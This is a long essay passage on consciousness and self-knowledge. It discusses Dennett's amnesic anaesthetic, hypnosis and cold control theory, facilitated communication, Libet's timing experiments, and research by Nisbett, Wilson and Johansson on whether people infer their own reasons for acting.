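In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), Dennett imagined an anaesthetic made of curare, which paralyses the patient, and a second drug that has no effect during the operation but afterwards erases all memory of it. The patient feels every cut but can't move or cry out. When she recovers she has no complaints, and as far as she can tell, she had an ordinary general anaesthetic. Dennett asked how we know that the anaesthetics in use are not like this.

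Most people would refuse Dennett's mixture even if it were cheaper and safer than the usual drugs. So they don't believe an operation was painless just because nobody remembers pain, and they think there is a fact about whether the patient suffered. Dennett's doubts about such facts concerned events lasting a fraction of a second, but an operation lasts long enough for the patient to notice the pain, think about it and try to escape.

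Tunstall's cuff partly answers Dennett's question. A patient who was only paralysed, and would later forget everything, could still squeeze when asked. In the study by Lennertz and colleagues, about nine patients in ten didn't squeeze. Ordinary anaesthetics must therefore do more than erase memory, at least in most people. But in a patient who signals pain and then forgets it, the anaesthetic may have worked uncomfortably like Dennett's mixture for a minute or two.

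A patient who doesn't squeeze may still be conscious. Her forearm may be too weak, or she may be having experiences unrelated to the operating theatre. People who were unresponsive under ketamine sometimes describe vivid experiences when they recover. With other sedatives, researchers have used Locke's method, waking volunteers repeatedly and asking what they had just experienced. This captures some experiences before volunteers forget them, though a volunteer may still forget one while waking up.

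Recordings of brain activity can't yet reliably show whether someone was aware. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues tested some proposed measures of awareness on six volunteers who were fully awake but paralysed. One measure, which had distinguished ordinary wakefulness from deep sedation almost perfectly, classified every recording from the paralysed volunteers as unaware, apparently because it had largely been measuring muscle activity. Another measure classified 93% of these recordings correctly, but a result from six people and one sedative is far from establishing a general test of consciousness. The volunteers remembered nothing from the sedated part of the experiment, though Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the sedative might have erased the memory of an experience.

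Dennett's second drug is pharmacologically conceivable. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms* reports that etomidate, another anaesthetic, normally sedates mice and impairs their memory. Mice that lack one type of receptor are still sedated, but their memory remains intact. The two effects must therefore depend partly on different mechanisms, so a drug could in principle have either one without the other.

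### How much does a missing memory tell us?

Suppose a patient remembers nothing about her operation. How likely is it that she squeezed someone's hand? The answer depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the probability that she squeezed, before we ask her anything, and let *r* be the probability that she would remember squeezing if she had done so. If nobody remembers a squeeze that never happened, Bayes's theorem gives

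probability that she squeezed, given no memory = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

The numerator is the probability that she squeezed and forgot. The denominator adds the probability that she never squeezed, giving the total probability that she has no memory of squeezing.

In the study by Lennertz and colleagues, *p* was about 0.11 for young adults just after intubation. At that rate, about 110 of a thousand such patients would squeeze and 890 wouldn't.

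| Chance of remembering a squeeze (*r*) | Squeezed and forgot | Never squeezed | Probability of a squeeze, given no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 890 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 890 | 5.8% |
| 0.95 | 5.5 | 890 | 0.6% |

A patient's lack of memory is strong evidence that she didn't squeeze if patients who squeeze nearly always remember it. But if they never remember, the probability that she squeezed stays at 11%.

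The evidence suggests that *r* is low. If all 37 patients who responded in that study were asked and none remembered the commands, *r* is probably below about 0.08, and the probability of a squeeze falls only to about 10%. *r* may be higher with other drugs. Linassi and colleagues list a small study in which all 12 patients responded and four remembered something, which would make *r* about a third and the probability between 7% and 8%. Reported recall also depends on how researchers ask about it. The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* puts awareness with later recall at one or two patients in a thousand, whereas a British audit that relied on patients' reports found about one in 8,000 among those who had received a relaxant.

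The assumption that nobody has a false memory may be wrong. Linassi and colleagues also list a study of 68 patients in which nobody responded to a command but five later reported a memory. These five may have been aware when no one was testing them, or they may have been remembering a dream or the recovery room. The formula also concerns only whether the patient squeezed, not whether the squeeze was conscious. Someone who thinks half of the squeezes are unconscious should start from a *p* of 0.055 for a *conscious* squeeze, but can't use the researchers' response rate to check whether half is right.

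The same arithmetic applies to the harpsichord player, except that nobody has a verified *p* for her volitions. Someone with no idea whether she willed a particular thumb movement would start at 50%. If a conscious volition would leave a memory 95% of the time, her failure to remember one should lower his estimate to about 5%. If it would leave a memory only 5% of the time, his estimate should still be about 49%. When Hamilton said that memory is in proportion to consciousness, he was in effect claiming that *r* is high for any properly conscious act. Stewart's theory makes *r* almost zero for a practised movement, so on that theory the player's lack of memory is not evidence for or against volitions.

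Measuring *r* in sober people would require acts that they had certainly performed consciously. Chen and Wyble's experiment with letters came fairly close. It suggests that *r* can rise from nearly zero to more than a half, even for one person doing one task, as soon as she expects the question.

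## Can an intention guide someone who denies having it?

A hypnotist tells a woman that her left arm is getting lighter and will soon float up by itself. The arm rises, and she watches it in surprise. Unlike the anaesthetised patients, she can talk as it rises, and she says that she isn't lifting it. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because she denies the intention during the act. If she is sincere, either the arm went up without her intending it, or she intended to lift it and has a false belief about her own mind.

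Dienes and Perner (2007) argue in *Executive control without conscious awareness* that she has a false belief. They call their view the *cold control theory* of hypnosis.

### "Lift the left arm!"

Cold control theory starts from the philosopher David Rosenthal's view that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a thought that she is in it. On this view, GY saw the things he guessed at in his blind field, but the seeing wasn't conscious because he had no thought that he was seeing them.

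When someone lifts her left arm in the ordinary way, she has an intention, which Dienes and Perner write as the order "Lift the left arm!" The order is about the arm, and it starts and guides the movement. She normally also has a second-order thought, "I am intending to lift my left arm", which is about the intention and makes it conscious. If she introspects, she also has a third-order thought, that she is aware of intending to lift it.

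According to Dienes and Perner, the hypnotised woman has the same intention, and it controls her arm in the same way. But she thinks she isn't intending to lift it, so the arm seems to rise by itself. They call this control "cold" because it lacks an accurate higher-order thought, or HOT. She has an intention by our definition, so this is a version of the unconscious explanation, though Anscombe would not call the lifting intentional. Someone who rejects Rosenthal's theory of consciousness could still agree that the woman intends to lift her arm but believes she doesn't, which is enough to explain her denial.

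A rising arm is weak evidence of an intention, because a simpler process might raise it. Dienes and Perner give a better example, in which some people, given the suggestion that they will forget the number four, count the fingers of one hand as "1, 2, 3, 5, 6" and can't say why they have too many. Counting is a very strong habit, so some process in them must detect when "four" is due and suppress it. In Debner and Jacoby's experiment, people who were apparently not conscious of a word failed to avoid using it. By the same logic, anyone who avoids "four" should be conscious of it, yet these people say they aren't. Dienes and Perner conclude that such control doesn't require awareness. A defender of Debner and Jacoby's method could instead conclude that these people are briefly aware of "four" and don't admit it to themselves.

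The distinction between second-order and third-order thoughts may also explain why some suggestions are harder than others. About 80% of people respond to simple suggestions about movement, but only 10% to 50% respond to suggestions that they will forget or hallucinate something. Suppose a moderately suggestible man correctly thinks "I am intending to lower my arm", but wrongly thinks that he is not aware of intending it. He will have lowering his arm in mind, but the arm will still seem to fall by itself. The same mistake won't help him forget "four", because the thought "I am intending not to say four" already contains "four". But Dienes and Perner also say that suggestions are harder if they take more effort, and with both explanations available, the theory can fit almost any order of difficulty.

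### Pretending, or telling the truth?

*Is hypnotic responding the strategic relinquishment of metacognition?* (Dienes, 2012) gives some reasons to think that most people in laboratory studies of hypnosis are not faking their responses to please the hypnotist. Highly suggestible people keep responding when they think they are alone, whereas people told to fake it stop. They also pass lie-detector tests that the fakers fail. Another study, *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness*, found no correlation between responses to suggestion and a measure of social desirability, though it could not rule out subtler effects of what people thought the experiment required. Even a woman who wants to be a good subject need not be lying. She might raise her arm on purpose and persuade herself that it floated, which is very close to what cold control theory describes.

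Her denial is true according to several rival theories. *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability*, a review of brain-imaging research, names cold control and *dissociated control* as the most widely used models of hypnosis. Kenneth Bowers and Erik Woody, who proposed dissociated control, relied on a common psychological model in which habitual actions compete and the most strongly triggered one is carried out. A supervisory system can override it, as when a driver remembers to leave her usual route to buy milk. Bowers and Woody thought that hypnosis weakens this system, so that the hypnotist's words trigger the movement directly. This automatic explanation works well for the arm but badly for counting, because a person acting from habit should say "four". Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, say that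 it conflicts with a large body of evidence that hypnotic responses depend on goals and deliberate control.

Irving Kirsch thinks that expecting the arm to rise can directly produce the experience, just as expecting relief can make a sugar pill relieve pain. Dienes and Perner object that expectation isn't so powerful. In one study, people who had seen a series of blank sheets were completely confident that the next would be blank too, but they all saw the "8" printed on it. The objection is good against Kirsch's account of hallucinations but less convincing for the arm, because a feeling of heaviness or lightness is much vaguer than a printed number and may be easier for expectation to alter.

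Ernest Hilgard defended the divided explanation, arguing that hypnosis splits the mind's executive system into two parts separated by a barrier of amnesia. His main evidence was the "hidden observer", a part of the person that could, for instance, report pain while the hypnotised person denied feeling any. But in many studies only about half of highly suggestible people produce a hidden observer, and its reports can depend on the demands of the situation. Dienes and Perner conclude that separate selves rarely, if ever, explain hypnotic responses.

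On other theories, the woman's case may not be special. Lush and Dienes describe *response set theory*, on which all behaviour is unintentional and the ordinary sense of agency is an illusion. She would then differ from the rest of us only in having lost the illusion. *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* describes a theory that hypnotic movements bypass the usual pathways, so the brain doesn't make its normal predictions about them and the person can't tell that she is their source.

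An experiment on the frontal lobes might have decided between cold control and dissociated control. In 2007 Dienes and Perner predicted that disrupting the frontal lobes with magnetic pulses would make people less responsive to suggestion, because executive control depends on that part of the brain. Dissociated control predicted the opposite. By 2012, however, Dienes was arguing that disrupting one frontal region makes people *more* responsive, and that this supports cold control because the region helps produce accurate thoughts about one's own mental states. This may be a reasonable refinement of cold control, but dissociated control predicted the increase first.

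### Turning words into gibberish

If hypnosis changes only what people believe about their intentions, it shouldn't enable them to do anything they couldn't do on purpose. The Stroop task seemed to provide a counterexample. People identify the colour of a word, and they are slower when the word RED is blue than when a neutral word such as SHIP is blue. This delay is hard to avoid because reading is automatic. But in 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues reported that highly suggestible people could greatly reduce it after a suggestion that the words would look like meaningless symbols.

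Raz's volunteers hadn't tried to do the same thing deliberately. In *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2021) compared the suggestion with a deliberate attempt. They gave highly suggestible students the suggestion under hypnosis, brought them out of it, and then used a clap to activate the suggestion during the task. In a separate block of trials, without the clap, the experimenter asked the students to voluntarily imagine that the words were gibberish. In a third block, the students just did the task.

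The pilot experiment, with 30 students, went against the theory. The suggestion cut the delay by 34 milliseconds, from 60 to 26, but the voluntary request cut it by only 9. The students had expected both to make the words equally meaningless, so expectation didn't explain the difference. The intention apparently worked better when people were unaware of it. Under the simplest version of cold control theory, there should be no difference, because a thought about an intention has no effect on how well the intention works.

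Palfi and colleagues then ran a larger experiment and registered their methods and analysis in advance. They reworded the voluntary request to make it clearer that people could achieve the same effect on purpose. This time the suggestion cut the delay by 28 milliseconds and the request by 32. The students still reported more control over the effect after the request, averaging 2.06 out of 3, compared with 1.48 after the suggestion. So the delay shrank by about the same amount even when students felt less in control, as the theory predicts.

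The support is modest, though. Palfi and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured a difference by 4 to 1 in the pilot, but no difference by about 3.7 to 1 in the larger experiment. Roughly pooling the two gives the suggestion an advantage of about 8 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 8, which is inconclusive. The second experiment deserves more weight because it was registered and its request was clearer. But its 48 students also described themselves as slightly hypnotised during the voluntary condition. If some of them were responding hypnotically in both conditions, almost any theory would predict equal results.

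People who did well with the suggestion also tended to do well with the request (a correlation of 0.70). Palfi and colleagues take this to suggest that people used the same strategy both times. However, both scores are reductions from the same baseline, so a student whose baseline happened to be unusually slow would seem to improve a lot in both conditions. Nobody knows what the strategy is. In other experiments by the same group, looking away from the words or blurring one's vision reduced the delay, but with a different pattern of reaction times. The group suggests that imagining the words as meaningless may itself be the strategy.

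*Phenomenological control as cold control* (Dienes, Lush and colleagues, 2022) reviewed later work and found no evidence that hypnosis gives people new abilities. This makes it more likely that suggestions and voluntary requests rely on the same kind of control. It doesn't directly show that a person responding to a suggestion has an intention, since a theory like Kirsch's could also allow suggestions and requests to be equally effective.

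A more direct test would change only what people think about their intentions. Peer Community in Registered Reports describes a study by Sheldrake and Dienes (2024) designed to do this. One group repeatedly considers what would help them imagine being unaware of an intention, while a control group only practises responding to suggestions. If the first group's movements feel more involuntary, that would support the theory, but that group will also have a clearer idea of what the experimenters want them to say.

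### Helpers who wrote the messages

Hypnotised people have at least heard that their acts will feel involuntary. In *facilitated communication*, helpers who weren't hypnotised and had sincerely tried not to influence a client's message wrote it themselves. The helper supports the hand of a client who can't speak, often because of autism or cerebral palsy, while the client seems to type. Clients who had never said a word appeared to write sentences and even long reports.

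*Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) summarises the controlled tests. In one, researchers asked the helper and the client separate questions through headphones, and the typed answers matched the questions the helper had heard. In others, they showed the client an object while the helper was out of the room, and afterwards the client couldn't name it with the helper's support. The helpers were evidently the source of the messages. Hundreds of them nevertheless said the client was, and it is hard to believe they were all lying.

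Composing a sentence is a better candidate for an unconscious intention than lifting an arm. The letters must be in the right order and the sentence must answer the question, so something in the helper must represent the message and guide the typing. Unlike a skilled typist, the helper doesn't seem to know that she is typing a word.

She may still be conscious of the word. Suppose she thinks, "He's going to say 'mother'", and then feels his hand move towards the *m*. She takes her thought for a guess about the client, but it is guiding her own hand. She is then conscious of the content of her intention but mistaken about its effect.

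Two experiments by Wegner and colleagues fit this interpretation quite well. Students who were asked to answer yes-or-no questions at random got 82% of easy questions right, such as whether a triangle has three sides, but only 54% of hard ones. In the second experiment, a chance to win $50 for the most random answers made no significant difference. Answers given within a second were close to random, and slower ones were more often right, perhaps because the right answer had to come to mind before it could influence the choice.

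In a third experiment, 19 students each rested two fingers on "yes" and "no" keys while a partner's fingers lay on top. The experimenters asked the students to detect, from tiny movements, which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was working for the experimenters and heard no questions. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right, and on average they credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers. Six credited the partner with more than half.

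The more strongly a student believed that facilitated communication works, the more credit she gave her partner, with a correlation of 0.80. The credit she gave had no clear relation to how many easy questions she got right. Wegner and colleagues conclude that producing an action and deciding who produced it are separate processes. That seems right, though the sample was small. Because the students stated their beliefs only after the task, the sense of a partner's influence may have produced the belief, rather than the other way round.

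These students knew they were pressing keys and meant to press them, but they were wrong about where the answers came from. So the experiment is good evidence that people can misjudge their own part in an act, but weaker evidence that they can have an intention without being aware of it. The long messages come closer to showing that, but to find out whether the helper had the word consciously in mind, someone would have to stop her halfway through typing it and ask what she was thinking.

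### Preparing for the wrong task

The hypnotised woman heard the hypnotist's words, and the helper had usually read or heard the question. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham asked whether an instruction that people don't consciously see can also change what they prepare to do. In an experiment they published in 2007, a shape on a screen told people to decide either whether the next word had two syllables or whether it stood for something concrete. Just before this shape, the researchers flashed another, which the visible shape then masked.

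When the hidden shape was the signal for the other task, people did worse at the task they had been told to do, even when they could not reliably identify the shape. Brain scans showed less activity in areas that the correct task uses and more in areas that the other task uses. The shape had apparently started to prepare them for a task they would have denied intending to do.

But these people knew which task they intended to do. They were unaware of the cue, and perhaps of some preparation that conflicted with their intention. If a driver glances at a sign for the wrong exit and her hand twitches on the wheel, we wouldn't normally say that she intended to take that exit. Also, a hidden square might make it harder to recognise the diamond that follows, which would explain the worse performance without any effect on preparation, though not so easily the extra activity in areas for the other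 task.

It is also difficult to show that people didn't see a cue. Researchers usually ask them to guess what it was, find that they do no better than chance, and then show that the cue affected their reaction times. In 2022 Sascha Meyen and colleagues argued that this comparison is misleading. Guessing right 53 times out of 100 is statistically indistinguishable from guessing blindly, but the same small amount of information, averaged over many people and hundreds of trials, could produce a clear difference in reaction times. So a clear effect on reaction times combined with chance-level guessing does not show that the cue affected behaviour more than it affected awareness. Meyen and colleagues reanalysed 15 influential studies of unconscious priming with a fairer comparison and concluded that many needed to be reinterpreted.

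David Shanks raised a related problem in 2017. Some researchers test everyone's awareness and then analyse only the people who scored at chance. A few of these people will have seen the cues but scored badly by luck, and they may produce the whole effect. Evidence that unseen cues influence executive control now needs larger samples and more sensitive tests of awareness than many earlier studies used, though neither criticism rules out such an influence. Hypnosis avoids this difficulty because everyone agrees that the woman heard the suggestion. The dispute is about whether she formed an intention in response to it.

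### When did you decide?

Someone who denies having an intention at one moment may acknowledge it half a second later. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues published the best-known attempt to time people's awareness of an intention. Volunteers watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. A slow build-up of brain activity, the *readiness potential*, began several hundred milliseconds earlier.

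Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare a movement before the person is aware of intending it. Lush and Dienes note that the build-up of brain activity before the movement may be partly an artefact. Brain activity fluctuates randomly, and if people move when a fluctuation is high enough, averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement will produce an apparent steady rise. Even if Libet was right about the brain, his conclusion depends on people's ability to say when they became aware of the urge.

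In a 2008 study, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett avoided asking people to report when they intended to move. People moved a finger whenever they liked while tones sounded at random moments. If a tone came when they were already intending to move, they had to cancel the movement; otherwise, they had to ignore the tone. Tones that came during an intention would therefore prevent movements, so there should be few tones just before the movements people did make. From the start of this gap, Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated that people could detect an intention about 1.4 seconds before moving, much earlier than in Libet's experiment.

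Both results may be right, because someone may be able to report an intention when asked before she notices it unprompted. Mele, if asked, could have said he was unlocking his office door even if he wasn't thinking about it. But the tone may produce what it is meant to detect. If people mistook a vague readiness to move for an intention, and cancelled some movements they had not yet intended, the estimate of 1.4 seconds would be too early.

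In 2019 Elisabeth Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues interrupted people with a coloured letter in a stream of letters and asked whether they had been preparing to move. Brain activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before interruptions where people said yes. Their answers therefore seem to reflect something already happening, though it is still uncertain whether they were aware of it before the letter appeared.

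William Banks and Eve Isham showed in 2009 that the reported time of a decision depends partly on what happens after the act. People pressed a button and heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later, which made the press seem to occur later than it did. The later the beep, the later they said they had decided. The beep can't have changed when they decided, since they had already pressed the button. In a second experiment, people watched their hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds, which moved the reported time of the decision 44 milliseconds later. They seem to have inferred when they had decided partly from when they appeared to act. But the reported time moved by only about a third of the delay, so they may also have used some more direct information.

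Later studies cast doubt on the 200 milliseconds itself. In 2017 Tomáš Dominik and colleagues had some people use the clock to time their movements before they timed the urge. These people placed the urge earlier than the movement, as Libet's volunteers did. People who timed the urge first, without that practice, placed it at about the same time as the movement. Another group replicated this in 2020. Perhaps people who have to report two events assume that the urge must have come first, or perhaps they don't understand what "the urge" refers to until they have distinguished it from the movement. Either way, people's reports don't simply give the moment when they noticed the urge.

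These findings complicate the use of Libet's clock to test cold control theory. In 2016 Peter Lush, Peter Naish and Zoltán Dienes found that highly suggestible people reported later times for their intentions than less suggestible people did, while experienced meditators reported earlier times. The theory predicts this if highly suggestible people have poor access to their intentions and meditators have good access. But if people partly infer when they formed an intention, the groups may differ in how they infer it.

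*Intentional binding* might measure intention without requiring people to report it. When someone presses a key that causes a tone, she judges the two events to be closer together in time than if something else had moved her finger. Dienes and colleagues propose using this effect to detect the absence of conscious intentions in hypnosis. However, Lush and Dienes report that when other information is closely matched, an event that merely causes another produces just as much binding as an intentional act. A hypnotised woman may therefore show little binding only because she believes she didn't cause the tone, a belief she could have reported.

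## Do people report their reasons or infer them?

Suppose the driver does remember changing to a lower gear on the way home, and deciding to do it. Her husband asks why, and she says there was a bend ahead. She may have noticed at the time that the bend was her reason. Or she may have inferred it just now, from the fact that there was a bend and that people usually change down for bends. Her answer sounds the same either way, and she may not know which she did.

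### Four pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly infer their reasons. In one of their experiments, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that the effect came from shoppers' habit of looking at everything before choosing.

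The shoppers were less wrong than they look. If the last pair seemed sheerer to a shopper, she was right about her reason and just didn't know what had made the stockings seem that way. No single shopper could have observed the effect of position, because it appears only across many people's choices. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

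Another of their experiments has a similar problem. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all of the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. But about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so those students' explanations may have been true.

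When the researchers specifically suggested that the word pairs had played a part, about a third of the students agreed. But their answers did not reliably show who had been influenced. For some words, no students reported an influence, and for others, more than twice as many reported one as could have been influenced.

### Reasons that anyone could guess

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour with theories that they share with everyone around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there probably did not observe that liking them caused his enjoyment. He knows that people generally enjoy parties for that reason, and he checks that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

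If so, someone who wasn't at the party should be able to explain his enjoyment about as well as he can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. Versions of the file differed in whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also told some readers that they would meet her. The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how far each of the five factors had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, said only how such a factor would influence them.

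Because different readers had different versions, the researchers could calculate each factor's actual effect. The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched those effects and how closely they matched the observers' guesses.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
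| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were strongly related to what the observers expected but had little relation to the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

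The correlations in the first column of the table are imprecise because each rests on only five points, one for each factor. The usual 95% interval around the −0.31 for liking runs from about −0.94 to 0.79, so the experiment can't rule out that readers knew quite well why they liked the applicant. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objects that similarity between participants and observers is confounded as evidence against access, and that Nisbett and Wilson's participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. The readers may have known what influenced their ratings of intelligence while the observers guessed well, just as two people can both be right about the time when one has looked at a clock and the other has guessed from the light.

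The two groups' shared mistakes are harder to explain this way. If the readers were consulting their own minds and the observers were consulting common sense, their errors about sympathy should have differed. They didn't, and this is Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence that both groups were relying on common sense.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

These experiments show that a group's explanations are wrong on the whole, but not that any particular person's explanation is wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a conjuring trick to catch wrong explanations from individuals. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the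 choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, a second card hidden behind the chosen photograph let the experimenter pass over a photograph of the other woman instead.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. The researchers then interviewed them with increasingly leading questions and also counted anyone who could pick out a switched photograph, even if they picked out unswitched ones too. This brought the total to no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing when the two women looked less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed a switch if they had been in such an experiment.

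Some participants explained their choice by a feature found only in the woman they had not chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations for switched photographs as detailed, emotional and certain as those for photographs that had not been switched.

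People can fail to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose, which Johansson and colleagues call *choice blindness*. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a test of this with jam and tea. People tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then explained their choice while sampling the one they had rejected. They noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

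The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that we can't recognise an invented reason by how confident or detailed it sounds. It doesn't establish the radical interpretation they mention, on which people normally invent their reasons and a truthful report is what needs explaining. Someone holding the photograph she really chose can see the smile that attracted her, so even if she is looking for a reason on the spot, she may well find the right one.

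It also leaves open whether the participants knew their reasons when they pointed. They may have remembered the result of the choice but forgotten what it was based on, just as people in attribute amnesia studies forget a letter they have just used. With only the photograph to go on, they would naturally look to it for reasons. Johansson and colleagues find forgetting unattractive as an explanation, because an intention is supposed to last long enough to guide what we do. But the participants had already pointed by the time they were asked, and they no longer needed to remember the face.

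### Asking for thoughts instead of causes

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that Nisbett and Wilson had asked the wrong questions. In Ericsson and Simon's theory, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to. If she says these aloud as they come up, or immediately afterwards, her report should be accurate. If the experimenter asks for something she never attended to, she can't remember it and has to infer it.

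For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head may attend in turn to 7 times 45, the result of 315, the 45 still to be multiplied by 10, and the total of 765. She can report all of these, but not how she knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because the answer came straight from long-term memory and she never attended to any earlier step. With more practice, she stops attending to further steps, which is why Ericsson and Simon expect a novice to be able to report more than an expert. On this account, Stewart's accountant might have named some of his subtotals if asked to add aloud, and Stewart's algebraist might have revealed whether he tried six before he said eight. Ericsson later applied the method to the golfers who talked while they putted.

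Ericsson and Simon give much evidence that such reports match behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated their rule on each trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. Thinking aloud usually slowed people down a little without changing how they approached a task. Asking them to explain themselves was more likely to change their approach, because they then had to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

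Many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were about things that couldn't have been in anyone's short-term memory. In one study, people who had accepted unusually strong electric shocks had to say why they took more than average, but none of them had been comparing themselves with the average. Other participants had to say how a story would have affected them if it had included a different passage, which they could only speculate about.

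The two sides disagree about an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. He first showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that this hint had helped and the real one hadn't.

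Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who failed to mention the real hint described the solution as coming in a single step, while everyone who described several steps did mention it. Perhaps the moving cord led some people directly to the solution without their attending to the cord. Their theory also fits the reports about the useless hint. People had attended to the twirling weight, so they could truthfully report seeing it, but they had to infer whether it had helped them, and they inferred wrongly.

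Ericsson and Simon's account of timing is less convincing. They say that in most of the studies the questions came too late for the relevant information to still be in short-term memory, but Nisbett and Wilson say they usually asked immediately, often within seconds. Johansson's participants explained their choices only a few seconds after making them, and this didn't prevent mistaken explanations. Asking promptly seems to help only if the question is about something the person had in mind.

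The two sides are closer on this point than they appear. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and that they can often report the intermediate results of their thinking. They deny only that people can observe the process that leads from one result to the next. The woman who multiplies 17 by 45 knows that she got 315 and then 765. She infers that the first led to the second, though here the inference is very safe.

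### Interpreting our own decisions

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks Nisbett and Wilson conceded too much. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that we have to interpret ourselves to know even what we have decided or believe. According to his theory, we understand our own minds with the same mental faculty we use to understand other people's. This faculty works on what we can perceive or imagine. In our own case that includes feelings, mental images and inner speech as well as behaviour, so we have much more evidence about ourselves than about anyone else. But a decision isn't a sight, a sound or a feeling, so the faculty has no direct access to it and must infer it from this evidence.

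Carruthers argues that we don't hear ourselves decide, even when we seem to. A driver may say to herself, "I'll take the ring road", and take it, but that sentence isn't the decision. A decision settles what she will do, while the sentence does so only if she also wants to do what she has told herself to do, or takes herself to be committed to it. If she said the same words while wondering how the plan sounded, she would have decided nothing. So she has to interpret her own inner speech, although she does it too quickly to notice.

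Carruthers also relies on people who confabulate without any sense that they are guessing. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In a well-known case, the psychologist Michael Gazzaniga showed the word "walk" to only the right half of such a patient's brain, and the patient got up to leave. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient said he was going to get a Coke. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not received the word, yet it seemed to him that he knew his own purpose. Carruthers argues that since interpretation can feel exactly like direct knowledge, feeling that we have direct knowledge doesn't show that we do.

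The point about the feeling is fair, but the patient is a poor model for other people. He may have had to interpret himself because surgery had cut off his usual access to his reasons. Similarly, people who lose their sight find their way by touch, but this doesn't show that sighted people do.

Most of the other evidence is about the causes of people's choices. The women who misjudged the effect of position still knew which stockings they had chosen. To support Carruthers, the evidence would have to show that people are wrong about the decision itself. Choice blindness comes closest, since participants accepted a choice they hadn't made, but they did so after someone had handed them false evidence. They may have known which woman they preferred when they pointed to her.

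Carruthers has the most difficulty explaining how people can know a thought when they have nothing to interpret. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people beepers that sound at random during the day and asks them what was in their experience just before the beep. They quite often describe a definite thought, such as wondering whether a friend will come by car, with no words, images or feelings that express it. If these descriptions are accurate, people sometimes know what they are thinking without the sort of evidence that Carruthers says they need.

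Carruthers answers that people infer the thought from their circumstances, such as what they were looking at and had just been doing, without realising it. As it stands, this answer could explain away almost any report, but Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers would make it testable. Suppose an observer knew everything the person could see and had a record of her recent words and images. If the observer could guess her unspoken thoughts about as well as she reported them, Carruthers's answer would be plausible. If she regularly reported thoughts that the observer couldn't guess, and those reports predicted what she did later, she would have to know them in some other way. Until someone does that experiment, his theory is well supported for the causes of our choices but much less so for the choices themselves.

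### How much does the rent matter?

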